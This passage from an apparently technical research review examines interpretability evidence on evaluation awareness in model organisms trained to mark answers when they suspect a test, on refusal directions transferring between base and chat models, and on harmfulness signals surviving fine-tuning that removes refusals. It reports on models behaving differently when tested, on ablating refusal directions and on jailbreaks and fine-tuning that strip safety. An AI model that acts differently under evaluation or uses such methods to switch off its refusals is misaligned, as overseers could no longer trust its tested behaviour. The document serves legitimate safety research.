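The probe results are much worse. On three of the four datasets, the vector predicts the sign no better than chance. The high score on BBH is an artefact of that dataset, whose prompts all begin with either "Answer" or "Make". This difference alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.97. The vector therefore controls a habit without detecting the situations where the model shows it.

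The likely reason is that the 16 pairs use explicit announcements of a test, while the trained model mostly reacts to questions that look like exam questions. It tended to print the sign on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question resembled a test (a rank correlation of 0.42). It was slightly less likely to print the sign where the original model had suspected the *user* of testing it (−0.09). Training may have tied the sign to a general notion of being tested, which several signals can activate, including the vector and exam-like questions.

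The 16-pair vector steered the model more strongly than a direction that scored higher at detecting tests. That direction, computed from the original model's own remarks about being tested, reached a median AUC of 0.66 across the four datasets, compared with 0.49 for the 16-pair vector. But when Donnelly and colleagues steered with each at the same strength on ordinary user requests, the direction from the remarks raised the sign rate from 4.4% to 12.9%, while the 16-pair vector raised it to 23.6%. The 0.66 may not reflect an ability to detect tests, because a few of the 12 neutral directions they tried did about as well.

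A similar doubt applies to the type-hint vector. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) computed a direction from the same 16 pairs in the Nemotron model that Hua and colleagues started from. At the last token of the prompt, this direction separated honesty-benchmark prompts from real user requests with an AUC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers, but was close to chance in the rest of the network.

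In both constructed cases, the evidence that the output effect is new or stronger is better than the evidence that input selectivity stayed constant. The original models respond differently to the 16 statements about testing, since the vector was made from that difference. Projecting the trained models' activations on the same statements onto the vector would show whether the difference has stayed the same.

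### What a known ground truth adds

A constructed case is useful mainly because the researchers choose the behaviour and its cue in advance. They can count annotations or section signs automatically, without the uncertainty of treating every "wait" as a backtrack. They also know which fact the documents taught, so there is little doubt about where a new effect came from.

With known ground truth, researchers can also tell when a method fails. With an ordinary model, nobody knows for each prompt whether the model recognised a test, and asking it changes the prompt. The section sign gives every answer a label. Donnelly and colleagues used these labels to check ten probes and two newer techniques for reading activations, and none was reliable. Montoya and colleagues had more success in their type-hint models. Their probes, trained on contrasts that did not involve code, reached AUCs of 0.81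 and 0.71 on coding answers whose reasoning no longer mentioned a test. However, their labels recorded whether a context was made to look like a test or like deployment, while Donnelly and colleagues' labels recorded which prompts the model itself would treat as tests.

A missing sign doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise a test. On tasks where the model acts as an agent with tools, it printed the sign at most 6.3% of the time, even when the system prompt said it was being evaluated. The model had presumably read that statement, so the habit of printing the sign may just not have carried over to a new format.

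### Whether ordinary training makes such links

In both model organisms, the training documents explicitly described the link between tests and the habit. Ordinary training rarely does this, but it could create a link indirectly, for instance by rewarding caution on prompts that happen to look like safety tests. We can't tell from either model organism how often that happens.

The open OLMo 3 models allow a more direct look because checkpoints from every stage of their training are public. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave 444 safety prompts to many of these checkpoints. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the model's chains of thought mentioned a possible test. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate, preference training lowered it sharply, and reinforcement learning raised it again, by about half on average between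 the first and last checkpoints measured in that stage. The first increase came from copying, since 21% of the example answers in a sample of the fine-tuning data mentioned being tested.

Bharadwaj and Kirk also checked whether these remarks went with different behaviour by comparing answers to the same question with and without a mention of testing. Reinforcement learning seemed to widen the difference in refusals, but the results varied so much between checkpoints that the trend is weak. They did not measure any directions.

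Heidari and colleagues recomputed the 16-pair direction at four stages of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the final reasoning model. The base model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) with the later ones. The three later directions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.998 or higher. Detection improved with supervised fine-tuning and then stayed roughly level.

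They then steered each checkpoint with its own direction, and a language-model judge scored how clearly the output showed awareness of being tested. In the 7B model, the largest steering effect grew at every stage. The direction and its ability to detect tests changed little after supervised fine-tuning, so the later growth looks like a case of ordinary training changing what the direction does but not what it responds to.

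The evidence that a test-detection direction comes to control a trained habit is thin. The strongest vectors in these experiments were as long as the average activation, about ten times the relative length that Donnelly and colleagues used at each layer. Heidari and colleagues compared their directions with random ones for detection but not for steering. The score also measures talk about tests, which an "evaluation" vector would more obviously produce than a change in how the model treats a request. Their abstract describes the growth in steering's effect as general, but the 32B model does not show it. At that size, steering had the most effect in the base model, less after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and more again in the reasoning model.

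## Refusal directions moved between base and chat models

Developers often release a base model together with its chat version, so researchers can check whether ordinary chat training changes what a feature does separately from what it responds to. For refusal, three findings seem to conflict. The chat model's refusal direction already responds to harmful requests in the base model. Base models also refuse some of those requests, and in some base models the chat direction controls the refusals. Yet the direction computed from a base model differs considerably from the chat model's, and it usually fails to control refusal in the base model.

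### The chat direction in base models

Arditi and colleagues showed in 13 chat models that ablating a single direction stops most refusals of harmful requests, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. They then asked whether safety training creates this direction or "hooks into" one that already exists. For four of the chat models, they ran harmful and harmless instructions through the chat model and its base model, and compared the activations at every layer with the chat model's direction.

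Activations in both the base and chat models had high cosine similarity with the refusal direction on harmful instructions and low similarity on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the base model already has this representation and that safety training repurposes it for refusal. If so, training gave an existing signal a new effect, as in the backtracking case.

The evidence about what the direction responds to is more direct here than for backtracking or test detection, because Arditi and colleagues tested the same direction on the same labelled inputs in both models and read the activations at the same token, a line break added after each instruction. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that in four Qwen3 base models, a neuron linked to refusal separated harmful from harmless prompts before any alignment training.

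What the direction responds to is less clear. The harmful instructions came from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from a set of everyday tasks, so the two groups also differ in topic. A direction that represented crime and violence would also separate them.

Arditi and colleagues did not steer the base models with the direction, so they could not tell whether its effect on refusal was new in the chat models. They assumed that base models don't refuse, since a base model given a question may continue with another question.

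### Base models that already refuse

Base models refuse some harmful requests, at least when the prompt looks like a conversation with an assistant. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to their chat versions. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. *SafeEvo* (2026) found refusal rates of 15% to 48% in models that had only been pretrained.

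The 2024 tests also used a refusal direction computed from each model with 32 pairs of instructions. Adding the direction from either the base or the chat model raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, but it also made them refuse harmless requests. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, ablating the direction nearly eliminated the base model's refusals.

So in these two models, the direction could already affect refusal before chat training, because the base model had components that turned the signal into a refusal. Training presumably strengthened the signal, the response to it, or both, which is a smaller change than Arditi and colleagues proposed.

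In LLaMA 1, adding a direction still caused refusals, but ablation did not stop the base model from refusing. In its chat version, Vicuna, ablation stopped refusals only when the researchers used the chat model's direction rather than the base model's. When they steered the LLaMA 1 base model with its own direction, it often said it didn't understand the request or wasn't able to help. Such replies count as refusals, but they may have little to do with harm. People online often say they can't help because they don't know how, and a model trained to predict that text could learn to do the same.

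### The base direction in chat models

Du and colleagues extended these tests to forward transfer. They computed a direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in each model, choosing the most effective layer and token position, and tested the direction on 100 prompts of each kind. Their refusal score is the share of replies that begin with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry".

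The table gives scores for three Llama-3.1-8B models: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, and Meta's final chat model. A dash marks an unreported combination.

| Model | Intervention | No intervention | Base direction | Fine-tuned model's direction | Chat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Add, harmless prompts | 0.01 | 0.59 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned | Add, harmless prompts | 0.01 | 0.85 | 1.00 | – |
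| Chat | Add, harmless prompts | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Base | Ablate, harmful prompts | 0.21 | 0.17 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned | Ablate, harmful prompts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.79 | – |
| Chat | Ablate, harmful prompts | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

The base direction makes the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests but has almost no effect in the chat model. With the direction added, the chat model refuses only 8% of harmless requests, and ablating it reduces refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 95%. The chat model's own direction works almost perfectly in both tests. The base direction also has very low cosine similarity with the directions from both post-trained models.

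The fine-tuned model is Tülu 3, which was trained from the same base as Meta's chat model but on different data. The chat model does not descend from it, so the scores of 0.59, 0.85 and 0.08 do not track successive stages of one training process. Du and colleagues suggest that preference training made the chat model less inclined to refuse, which would explain why the base direction works in one model and not the other. The difference in training data could also explain it.

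Adding Tülu's direction to Meta's chat model makes it refuse 98% of harmless prompts, and ablating that direction reduces its refusals of harmful prompts to 36%. Two separate rounds of post-training therefore produced partly interchangeable directions, though neither is close to the base model's. This makes it less likely that the chat direction is a quirk of one company's training data.

The ablation results for Tülu are hard to interpret. Removing Tülu's own refusal direction lowers the refusal score only from 0.99 to 0.79, so it is not surprising that the base model's direction fails in the same test.

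Du and colleagues repeated the forward transfer in the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, two of the models from the 2024 tests:

| Chat model | Intervention | No intervention | Base direction | Own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Add, harmless prompts | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Ablate, harmful prompts | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Add, harmless prompts | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
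| Gemma 2 9B | Ablate, harmful prompts | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

They describe both transfers as unsuccessful, which is fair for Gemma but not for ablation in Qwen. Ablating the base direction in Qwen lowers the refusal score by 0.72, which is 89% of the 0.81 reduction from ablating the model's own direction. Forward transfer of refusal is poor in two families and mixed in the third.

### A direction that does transfer

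For comparison, Du and colleagues found that post-training preserves both what a model's truthfulness direction responds to and what it does. They computed the direction from true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and used it to classify new statements and to change the model's answers.

On the "cities" statements, a probe from the base model classified the Llama chat model's activations with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the chat model's own probe. Across all six sets of statements, the difference in accuracy between the two probes ranged from −2.3 to +3.8 percentage points.

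Steering transferred equally well. The models had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", and the steering score is the change in the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", as a fraction of the largest possible change. For example, if this difference starts at −0.8 and steering raises it to 0.8, the change is 1.6 out of a possible 1.8, for a score of 0.89. On "cities", the base direction scored 0.90 in the chat model and the chat model's own direction scored 0.88. The two directions' scores differed by at most 0.04 on any set.

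The truthfulness result shows that a difference-in-means direction can survive chat training. But the truthfulness experiments were much easier to match across models than the refusal experiments. All three Llama models read the same plain-text statements, and Du and colleagues computed the directions at the same layer and at the last token. The base model can already answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", so there is no floor effect. For refusal, the prompt format and token position differed between the Llama models, and the base model rarely refused. These differences could explain some of the contrast between truthfulness and refusal.

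### Why the results can all be true

The 2024 tests included *backward* transfer, from chat model to base model, while Du and colleagues tested *forward* transfer, from base to chat. Success in one does not imply success in the other. The choice of models can't explain the difference in results, because both studies include Gemma 2 9B. The refusal directions from its base and chat models both affect refusal in the base model, but only the chat direction has much effect in the chat model.

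This asymmetry is the opposite of the one seen with patched factual states and with steering vectors trained on mathematics, where forward transfer worked better. It also matches none of the three idealised patterns for the transfer test. Neither direction would work in the base model if training had only added a reader, and the chat direction would fail there if the signal had only moved.

A difference in means captures everything that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts, including things that have no effect on refusal. Suppose the activations have two axes, and later layers use only the first to decide whether to refuse. The second carries some other difference between the prompts, such as topic. Harmless prompts are at (0, 0) in both models. Harmful prompts are at (1, 4) in the base model, where the refusal signal is weak, and at (4, 1) in the chat model, where training has strengthened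 it. The differences in means are therefore (1, 4) and (4, 1), and their cosine similarity is 8/17, or about 0.47.

Suppose the base model refuses when the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 and the chat model refuses when it exceeds 2. The table gives the first coordinate after each intervention.

| Intervention | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Add base direction to a harmless prompt | 1, refuses | 1, complies |
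| Add chat direction to a harmless prompt | 4, refuses | 4, refuses |
| Ablate base direction on a harmful prompt | 0, complies | 3.5, refuses |
| Ablate chat direction on a harmful prompt | −0.9, complies | 0, complies |

Both directions work in the base model, but only the chat direction works in the chat model, as in Gemma. Harmful prompts in the base model also project positively onto the chat direction, by about 1.9 units, so Arditi and colleagues' result holds. But the later layers read the same axis in both models, and training has only strengthened the refusal signal, weakened the other difference and raised the threshold.

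Real models may not work this way. Chat training could also have changed the readers, so that a signal that used to cause refusals no longer does. As in the earlier toy model, failure at one strength is not enough to show that, because in this example adding three times the base direction would make the chat model refuse. Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length, so their results do not distinguish these cases.

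The effect of ablation depends on the vector's angle, not its length. If the cosine similarity between two directions is c, ablating one of them at a given layer leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the signal that lay along the other. At a cosine of 0.5, 75% of the signal remains. The low cosine alone is therefore roughly enough to explain why ablating the base direction did not remove refusals from the Llama chat model, so this result adds little evidence that the readers changed.

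Two directions can also have a low cosine and still have similar effects. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions from 11 sets of prompts that a chat model should decline for different reasons, including danger, missing information and requests beyond its abilities. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. Steering with any of the directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

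Ablation distinguished these directions better than steering did. Removing the safety direction stopped most safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of prompts in the sets about missing information and limited abilities. Steering can make two directions look equivalent even when the model's refusals depend on them to different degrees. Joad and colleagues tuned the steering strength until refusals were common, which may explain why their dissimilar directions worked in a chat model while Du and colleagues' base-model directions mostly did not.

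Forward transfer also succeeded in an earlier case. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) steered the Llama 2 7B chat model with vectors taken from the base model for several behaviours, including refusal. The effect transferred well, especially between layers 10 and 15. These vectors came from contrasting different answers to the same multiple-choice questions, which leaves out most of the differences in topic between harmful and harmless requests. This method may therefore isolate what the model is about to do more cleanly than a contrast between two groups of prompts.

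### Token positions, layers and strengths

Du and colleagues selected the best token position for each model separately. In Llama, they read the base direction four tokens from the end of the prompt, Tülu's direction two tokens from the end, and the chat direction at the last token. The base prompt ends with a short "Assistant:" label, so the fourth-last token probably belongs to the user's instruction, while the chat direction comes from the point just before the reply begins. The base direction may therefore mostly represent the content of the request, and the chat direction the coming refusal. These could be different vectors, because chat models can represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

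This can't be the whole explanation, since in Gemma both directions came from layer 23 and the last token, and forward transfer failed anyway.

Using each direction only at the layer where it was found can also hide a successful transfer. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) studied a Llama 2 chat model after further training on medical data. Such training can change which layer a refusal direction works best in, so one of the paper's tests wrote the original chat model's direction into the weights of the layer selected for the fine-tuned model. This cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack from 31% to 4%. The original direction was still useful after the medical training, though both checkpoints were chat models.

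The strength of the intervention also matters. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), adding a chat model's own refusal direction at its natural length made Qwen and Llama refuse harmless prompts but had no effect in Mistral or Gemma. Ablation lowered refusals of harmful prompts in Command-R and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama, but raised them in Qwen and Gemma. By contrast, Du and colleagues found that ablating Gemma's own direction removed every refusal. Results evidently depend heavily on the setup, so a failed transfer means little unless the receiving model's own direction works under the same conditions.

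The same experiments provide another example of a direction that can be used to detect a behavior but not to control it reliably. In every model, a low projection on the refusal direction predicted unsafe tool calls, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86, even where ablating the direction had the opposite of the expected effect.

### Prompt formats and refusal phrases

The prompt format affects how often a base model refuses. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested how the first few tokens of the reply affect the OLMo-3-7B base model. When the reply began with "I'm sorry", the model refused both safe and unsafe requests. It gave harmful answers to 42.4% of unsafe requests when the reply began with a space and then "Okay", but to only 0.2% when a blank line came before "Okay".

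If a blank line can do that, a base model's refusal rate depends partly on its prompt. So does a direction computed from that prompt, because a difference in means can only include distinctions the model makes when given that prompt. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen base model received markup close to its chat version's, and forward transfer worked best in that family. Llama's base model received plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, and transfer failed. Gemma's base prompt was close to its chat format, but transfer failed there too, so the format is at most part of the reason the results differed.

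Counting refusal phrases can also misclassify a base model's replies. It can miss refusals in unusual wording and count a confused "I can't" as a refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that phrase matching doesn't check whether a reply is coherent or contains harmful content, and they used a separate classifier to measure safety.

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared phrase matching with a safety classifier on 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For the Gemma base model, phrase matching found one refusal (0.4%) and the classifier found eight (3.2%), which is only weak evidence that phrase matching undercounts refusals in base models. For a version with supervised fine-tuning, phrase matching found 36.0% refusals and the classifier found none. A classifier trained to detect harmful content is poor at detecting refusals of harmless requests, because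 a polite refusal is safe. Judging whether a reply declines the request, and separately whether it gives a safety reason, would help with both kinds of error.

### Chat transcripts in pretraining data

The training data of newer base models may include many refusals written by chatbots. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, so its replies could have entered their training data. According to Alibaba's report on the later Qwen2, that model's pretraining data included instruction examples and text generated by earlier Qwen models. A base model trained on such data has already received some of the training that the comparison with a chat model is meant to isolate.

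However, models can refuse without training on chatbot text. LLaMA 1 7B was trained on data that predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data, refused 13%. Unlike the newer models, LLaMA 1 had no single direction whose ablation stopped the base model's refusals. Chatbot transcripts in the newer models' training data could explain this difference, but LLaMA 1 is also less capable and differs from them in other ways, and one model is not enough to separate these explanations.

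Pretraining data may also have effects that don't appear until a later stage of training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained six versions of a model with different data in the last part of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the versions refused at similar rates, but the same preference training then made their rates diverge. The version prepared with safety data refused harmful requests most consistently.

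### Later checkpoints and the size of the change

Most of the evidence so far comes from released models whose training differs in many ways. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem controlled for these differences better by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B base models themselves. They used supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written safety reasoning, and a form of preference training. In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other methods. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and preference training were closer to each other than to the direction from fine-tuning on safety reasoning.

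Random variation in the prompts is unlikely to have caused the change. When Du and colleagues resampled the prompts and recomputed the directions, the cosine similarity usually stayed above 0.9, though it fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in early and middle layers of the post-trained Qwen models. This supports their finding that post-training changes the difference in means. For the reasons given above, it doesn't establish that the base model's refusal mechanism stopped working.

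In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) followed successive released checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using a language-model judge instead of a phrase list to identify refusals. The base model rarely refused, so ablating its refusal direction could have little effect. A working direction was present after supervised fine-tuning. It stayed closely aligned with the final model's direction through preference training and reinforcement learning, and its length changed little.

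Ablation nevertheless had a much larger effect at the later checkpoints than after supervised fine-tuning, even though every checkpoint refused nearly all harmful prompts before ablation. It was also hard to stop Tülu, another model with only supervised fine-tuning, from refusing by ablating its own direction. In OLMo 2, the later stages seem to have made refusal depend more heavily on a direction that barely changed. This is a better candidate for a divergence between what a feature does and what it responds to than the change from base to chat model, though the stages also differed in data and Labunets did not isolate which of them was responsible.

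## Harmfulness recognised but no longer refused after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary tasks often makes it comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse, and training on examples of compliance does so more directly. Such training could damage the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it could leave that ability intact but break its connection to refusal. Only the second would be a divergence between what a feature responds to and what it does.

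Testing whether a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful prompts it no longer refuses requires a measure of harmfulness separate from refusal. A standard refusal direction is a poor choice because it usually comes from comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmless prompts that it answered.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, read a chat model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markup that closes the user's turn. Both positions can carry information about the entire instruction, because the model has seen all of it by the first position.

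The researchers sorted instructions by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Activations for refused harmful instructions formed one cluster, and activations for accepted harmless ones formed another. The researchers then compared the model's mistakes with these clusters. At the last instruction token, harmful instructions that the model had accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless instructions that it had refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last prompt token the pattern reversed, so the activations there matched whether the model refused.

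The harmfulness direction is the difference between the cluster means at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction comes from the last prompt token. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But adding either one to a harmless instruction makes the model refuse, so ordinary steering doesn't show that they do different things.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a "reply inversion" test. After each request, they ask the model whether the request could cause harm, and tell it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The correct answer is then a word that normally begins a compliant reply when the request is harmful, and one that normally begins a refusal when it is harmless.

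For a request to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". Adding the harmfulness direction therefore pushes the model toward "Certainly" and adding the refusal direction pushes it toward "No", although adding either one causes refusal in an ordinary conversation.

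Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the refusal direction generally leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. The test supports this less well, because the bomb example shows that the refusal direction promotes "No" even when "No" is wrong. A "No" about the cake therefore doesn't reveal the model's judgement.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared harmfulness scores at the last instruction token and the last prompt token in 15 chat models. They took prompts that one model refuses and another answers, and tested whether each model's score follows its own decision. Their statistic is 0 for a score that depends only on the prompt, and about 0.45 for the model's probability of opening with a refusal. It was 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last prompt token. This supports the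 claim that the signal at the last instruction token is largely separate from the model's decision.

### What survives fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this barely changed the models' internal judgement of harmfulness, measured by which cluster the activations were closer to. They report on their project page that the internal refusal signal also barely changed. If that is right, the failure occurs even later, between the refusal signal and the reply.

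*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a similar test. The researchers trained a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts in undamaged chat models, then applied it without retraining to versions whose safety a few fine-tuning examples had compromised. Its AUC was between 0.892 and 0.997 in all 24 Llama conditions, compared with 0.958 to 0.973 in cross-validation on the undamaged models. Showing a divergence requires a fixed-direction comparison like this one. However, the damaged models processed the same prompts used to train the probe, which may have raised the scores somewhat.

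The two groups stayed separate, but their scores shifted. The further the average score shifted, the less accurate the original threshold became (a rank correlation of −0.80). Resetting the threshold with harmless prompts gave accuracies from 0.45 to 0.97 on sets of 200 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. In some cases this was worse than calling every prompt harmful, which would score 0.67.

The AUC doesn't change when every prompt's projection shifts by the same amount, but the model's behaviour might. Suppose harmful inputs have a projection of 2, harmless ones have a projection of 0, and the later layers cause a refusal when the projection exceeds 1. If fine-tuning lowers every projection by 1.5, the AUC is still 1, but harmful inputs now reach only 0.5 and the model complies, even though the later layers are unchanged. A stable AUC therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the components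 that read the signal.

Most of the surviving signal evidently comes from pretraining. Three base models with no safety training separated the same prompts with an AUC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for their chat versions. The base-model projections on chat refusal directions also suggested that pretraining was the main source. A small amount of fine-tuning is unlikely to erase a signal so well established, so we can infer little from its survival about whether the changes made by safety training survived.

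The signal may not involve much understanding of harm, either. Mishra and colleagues reworded requests so that harmful ones looked innocent and harmless ones looked alarming. On ordinary prompts, activation-based detectors had an AUC of at least 0.998. On the reworded prompts, Zhao and colleagues' cluster measure fell to a median AUC of 0.62, while a simple classifier that used only words and word pairs reached 0.75. The classifier had far more training examples, but giving the cluster measure the same number raised its AUC only to 0.65.

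A linear probe trained on that larger set did better, at 0.81, but a classifier using general-purpose sentence embeddings was nearly as good, at 0.79. The probe was clearly better only on harmful requests wrapped in a persuasive argument, where its AUC was 0.11 higher. So part of what remains after fine-tuning could be a representation of topic and vocabulary, which any model that can still process the prompt would have. Testing fine-tuned models on reworded prompts would show how much else remains.

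### Which step fails

If the harmfulness signal survives fine-tuning, something after it must have changed. To find that change in Llama-3-8B, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, projected activations onto two directions before and after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. They computed the harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless prompts, and the compliance direction from complying and refusing replies to the same prompts. On harmful requests, the harmfulness projection barely changed, but the compliance projection rose considerably from the middle layers onwards.

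This would fit the outweighed reader in the earlier toy model, where refusal fails because something else pushes harder towards compliance. But Zhang and colleagues took both measurements at the last prompt token, which Zhao and colleagues found encodes the model's decision rather than its judgement of harm. Projection size also depends on each direction's scale, so the two changes are hard to compare without knowing how far apart harmful and harmless prompts were initially. Zhang and colleagues recognised that the harmfulness projection alone could not show whether the model still told the groups apart, so they checked with two-dimensional plots, in which the groups stayed clearly separate.

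Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, followed the competition between refusal and compliance through a model's layers. They first gave a Llama-3.1-8B chat model extra safety training, after which it complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary, harmless instruction examples, it complied with 59.6% of those requests.

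They then used the logit lens to see which tokens the activations favour at each layer. At the position where the reply begins, they subtracted the highest score (logit) among a set of compliance tokens from the highest among a set of refusal tokens:

margin = highest refusal logit − highest compliance logit

In the safety-trained model, the margin becomes positive in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal logit still rises through the middle and late layers, but the compliance logit rises earlier and ends up higher, so the margin never becomes positive. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning left the refusal signal in place and that compliance overrides it.

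The negative margin is informative, but the rising refusal logit is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so a logit is meaningful only relative to the others. The measurement also covers only harmful prompts. If the refusal logit rises just as much on harmless prompts, the rise isn't a response to harm.

### What the patching result means

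Guo and colleagues also used activation patching between the two checkpoints. For each harmful prompt, they replaced the fine-tuned model's state after one layer with the safety-trained model's, and measured how much of the difference in margin this restored:

effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (safety-trained margin − fine-tuned margin)

Patching the final layer gave an effect of 0.969, where 1 means full recovery. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that computation in the final layer is the main cause of the lost refusals.

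However, a figure close to 100% is almost guaranteed. After the final layer, the model only normalises the state and multiplies it by the output matrix to get the logits for the next token. If fine-tuning had left those two operations unchanged, the patched model would produce the same logits as the safety-trained model, and the effect would be exactly 100%. This would be true of any behaviour and any pair of checkpoints, even if all the damage were in the first layer. The missing 3.1% probably reflects small changes to the last two operations.

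The patches at earlier layers are more informative because later layers still have to turn the copied state into an output. Guo and colleagues report that the effect grew with depth and became dominant at the final layer. If fine-tuning had damaged only the early layers, copying the state from before fine-tuning into the middle layers should have restored refusal. The weak effects there suggest that the later layers now tend to produce compliance even when they receive that state.

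The experiment also included patching in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model into the safety-trained one. A weak effect at a middle layer means the safety-trained model's later layers still produce a refusal from the fine-tuned model's state. This is the experiment's best evidence that the fine-tuned model's earlier layers still supply what is needed for refusal.

Both arguments are incomplete because each patch changes only one token position. Later layers can still draw information from the rest of the prompt, including the last instruction token, where Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness signal. A middle-layer patch could therefore have little effect because the important information hasn't yet reached the patched position. Replacing the states at every position would rule out this explanation.

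Guo and colleagues' margin also covers only the first word of the reply, and a model can begin to refuse and then comply, so restoring the margin does not necessarily restore refusal. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, found this behaviour in a coding model after harmful fine-tuning. For 32 harmful requests, the model gave refusal openings a combined probability of at least 0.9, yet 22 of its replies went on to provide harmful content.

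### Lost ability as a confound

Fine-tuning also made Guo and colleagues' Llama model generally less capable. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores about 25%, fell from 63.1% to 47.2%. Some of the changes in its activations may therefore reflect general damage rather than a specific loss of the connection between recognising harmfulness and refusing.

A model can stop refusing without general damage, though. A Qwen2.5-7B model with the same extra safety training went from complying with no harmful requests to complying with 67.5% of them, while its MMLU score fell only from 73.7% to 68.7%. In Llama, a gentler training method with a larger set of ordinary examples raised compliance to 31.2% and left the MMLU score unchanged. Repeating the logit-lens and patching experiments on that Llama model would remove most of the confound.

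Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusal is to small changes in the weights. After fine-tuning, this sensitivity was 11.2 times higher in part of the final layer, compared with 1.2 times for a science-question task. They see this as evidence that the damage is concentrated near the output. But sensitivity measures how much a further change to those weights would matter. It doesn't show how much fine-tuning had already changed them or what they compute.

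They offer quick recovery as further evidence that the model kept its representations of harm. Ten safety examples brought compliance with harmful requests back to 0%, and 50 were enough even after a much larger round of ordinary fine-tuning. But after that larger round, the Llama model scored only 27.6% on MMLU, close to guessing. If a model in that state can relearn refusal from 50 examples, fast relearning is poor evidence that its internal representations are intact.

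A model that refuses everything would also score 0%. Guo and colleagues tested the recovered models on general benchmarks, which don't measure whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests. They also reduced compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training by starting the reply with a fixed apology, but this result has the same problem. As described earlier, an "I'm sorry" opening made a base model refuse safe and unsafe requests alike.

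A more direct test would add the original harmfulness direction to the fine-tuned model at a range of strengths and measure the refusal margin. Repeating the reply-inversion test would also help. If the direction still changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly" but no longer caused refusals, fine-tuning would have removed only some of its effects.

*HARC* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions across prompt and response. It reports better safety without a loss of general ability, which makes sense if the link between the two signals is a weak point. *HARC* describes jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals, as suppressing both directions, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact.

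### Directions that rotate

Tian and colleagues' measurements seem to contradict the idea that fine-tuning preserves the harmfulness representation. After they fine-tuned five models on harmful examples, the models' harmfulness directions had rotated by 54.4° on average, and by 69° and 72° in two Llama models. When Du and colleagues resampled their own prompts, refusal directions usually rotated by less than 26°, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain the 54.4° average.

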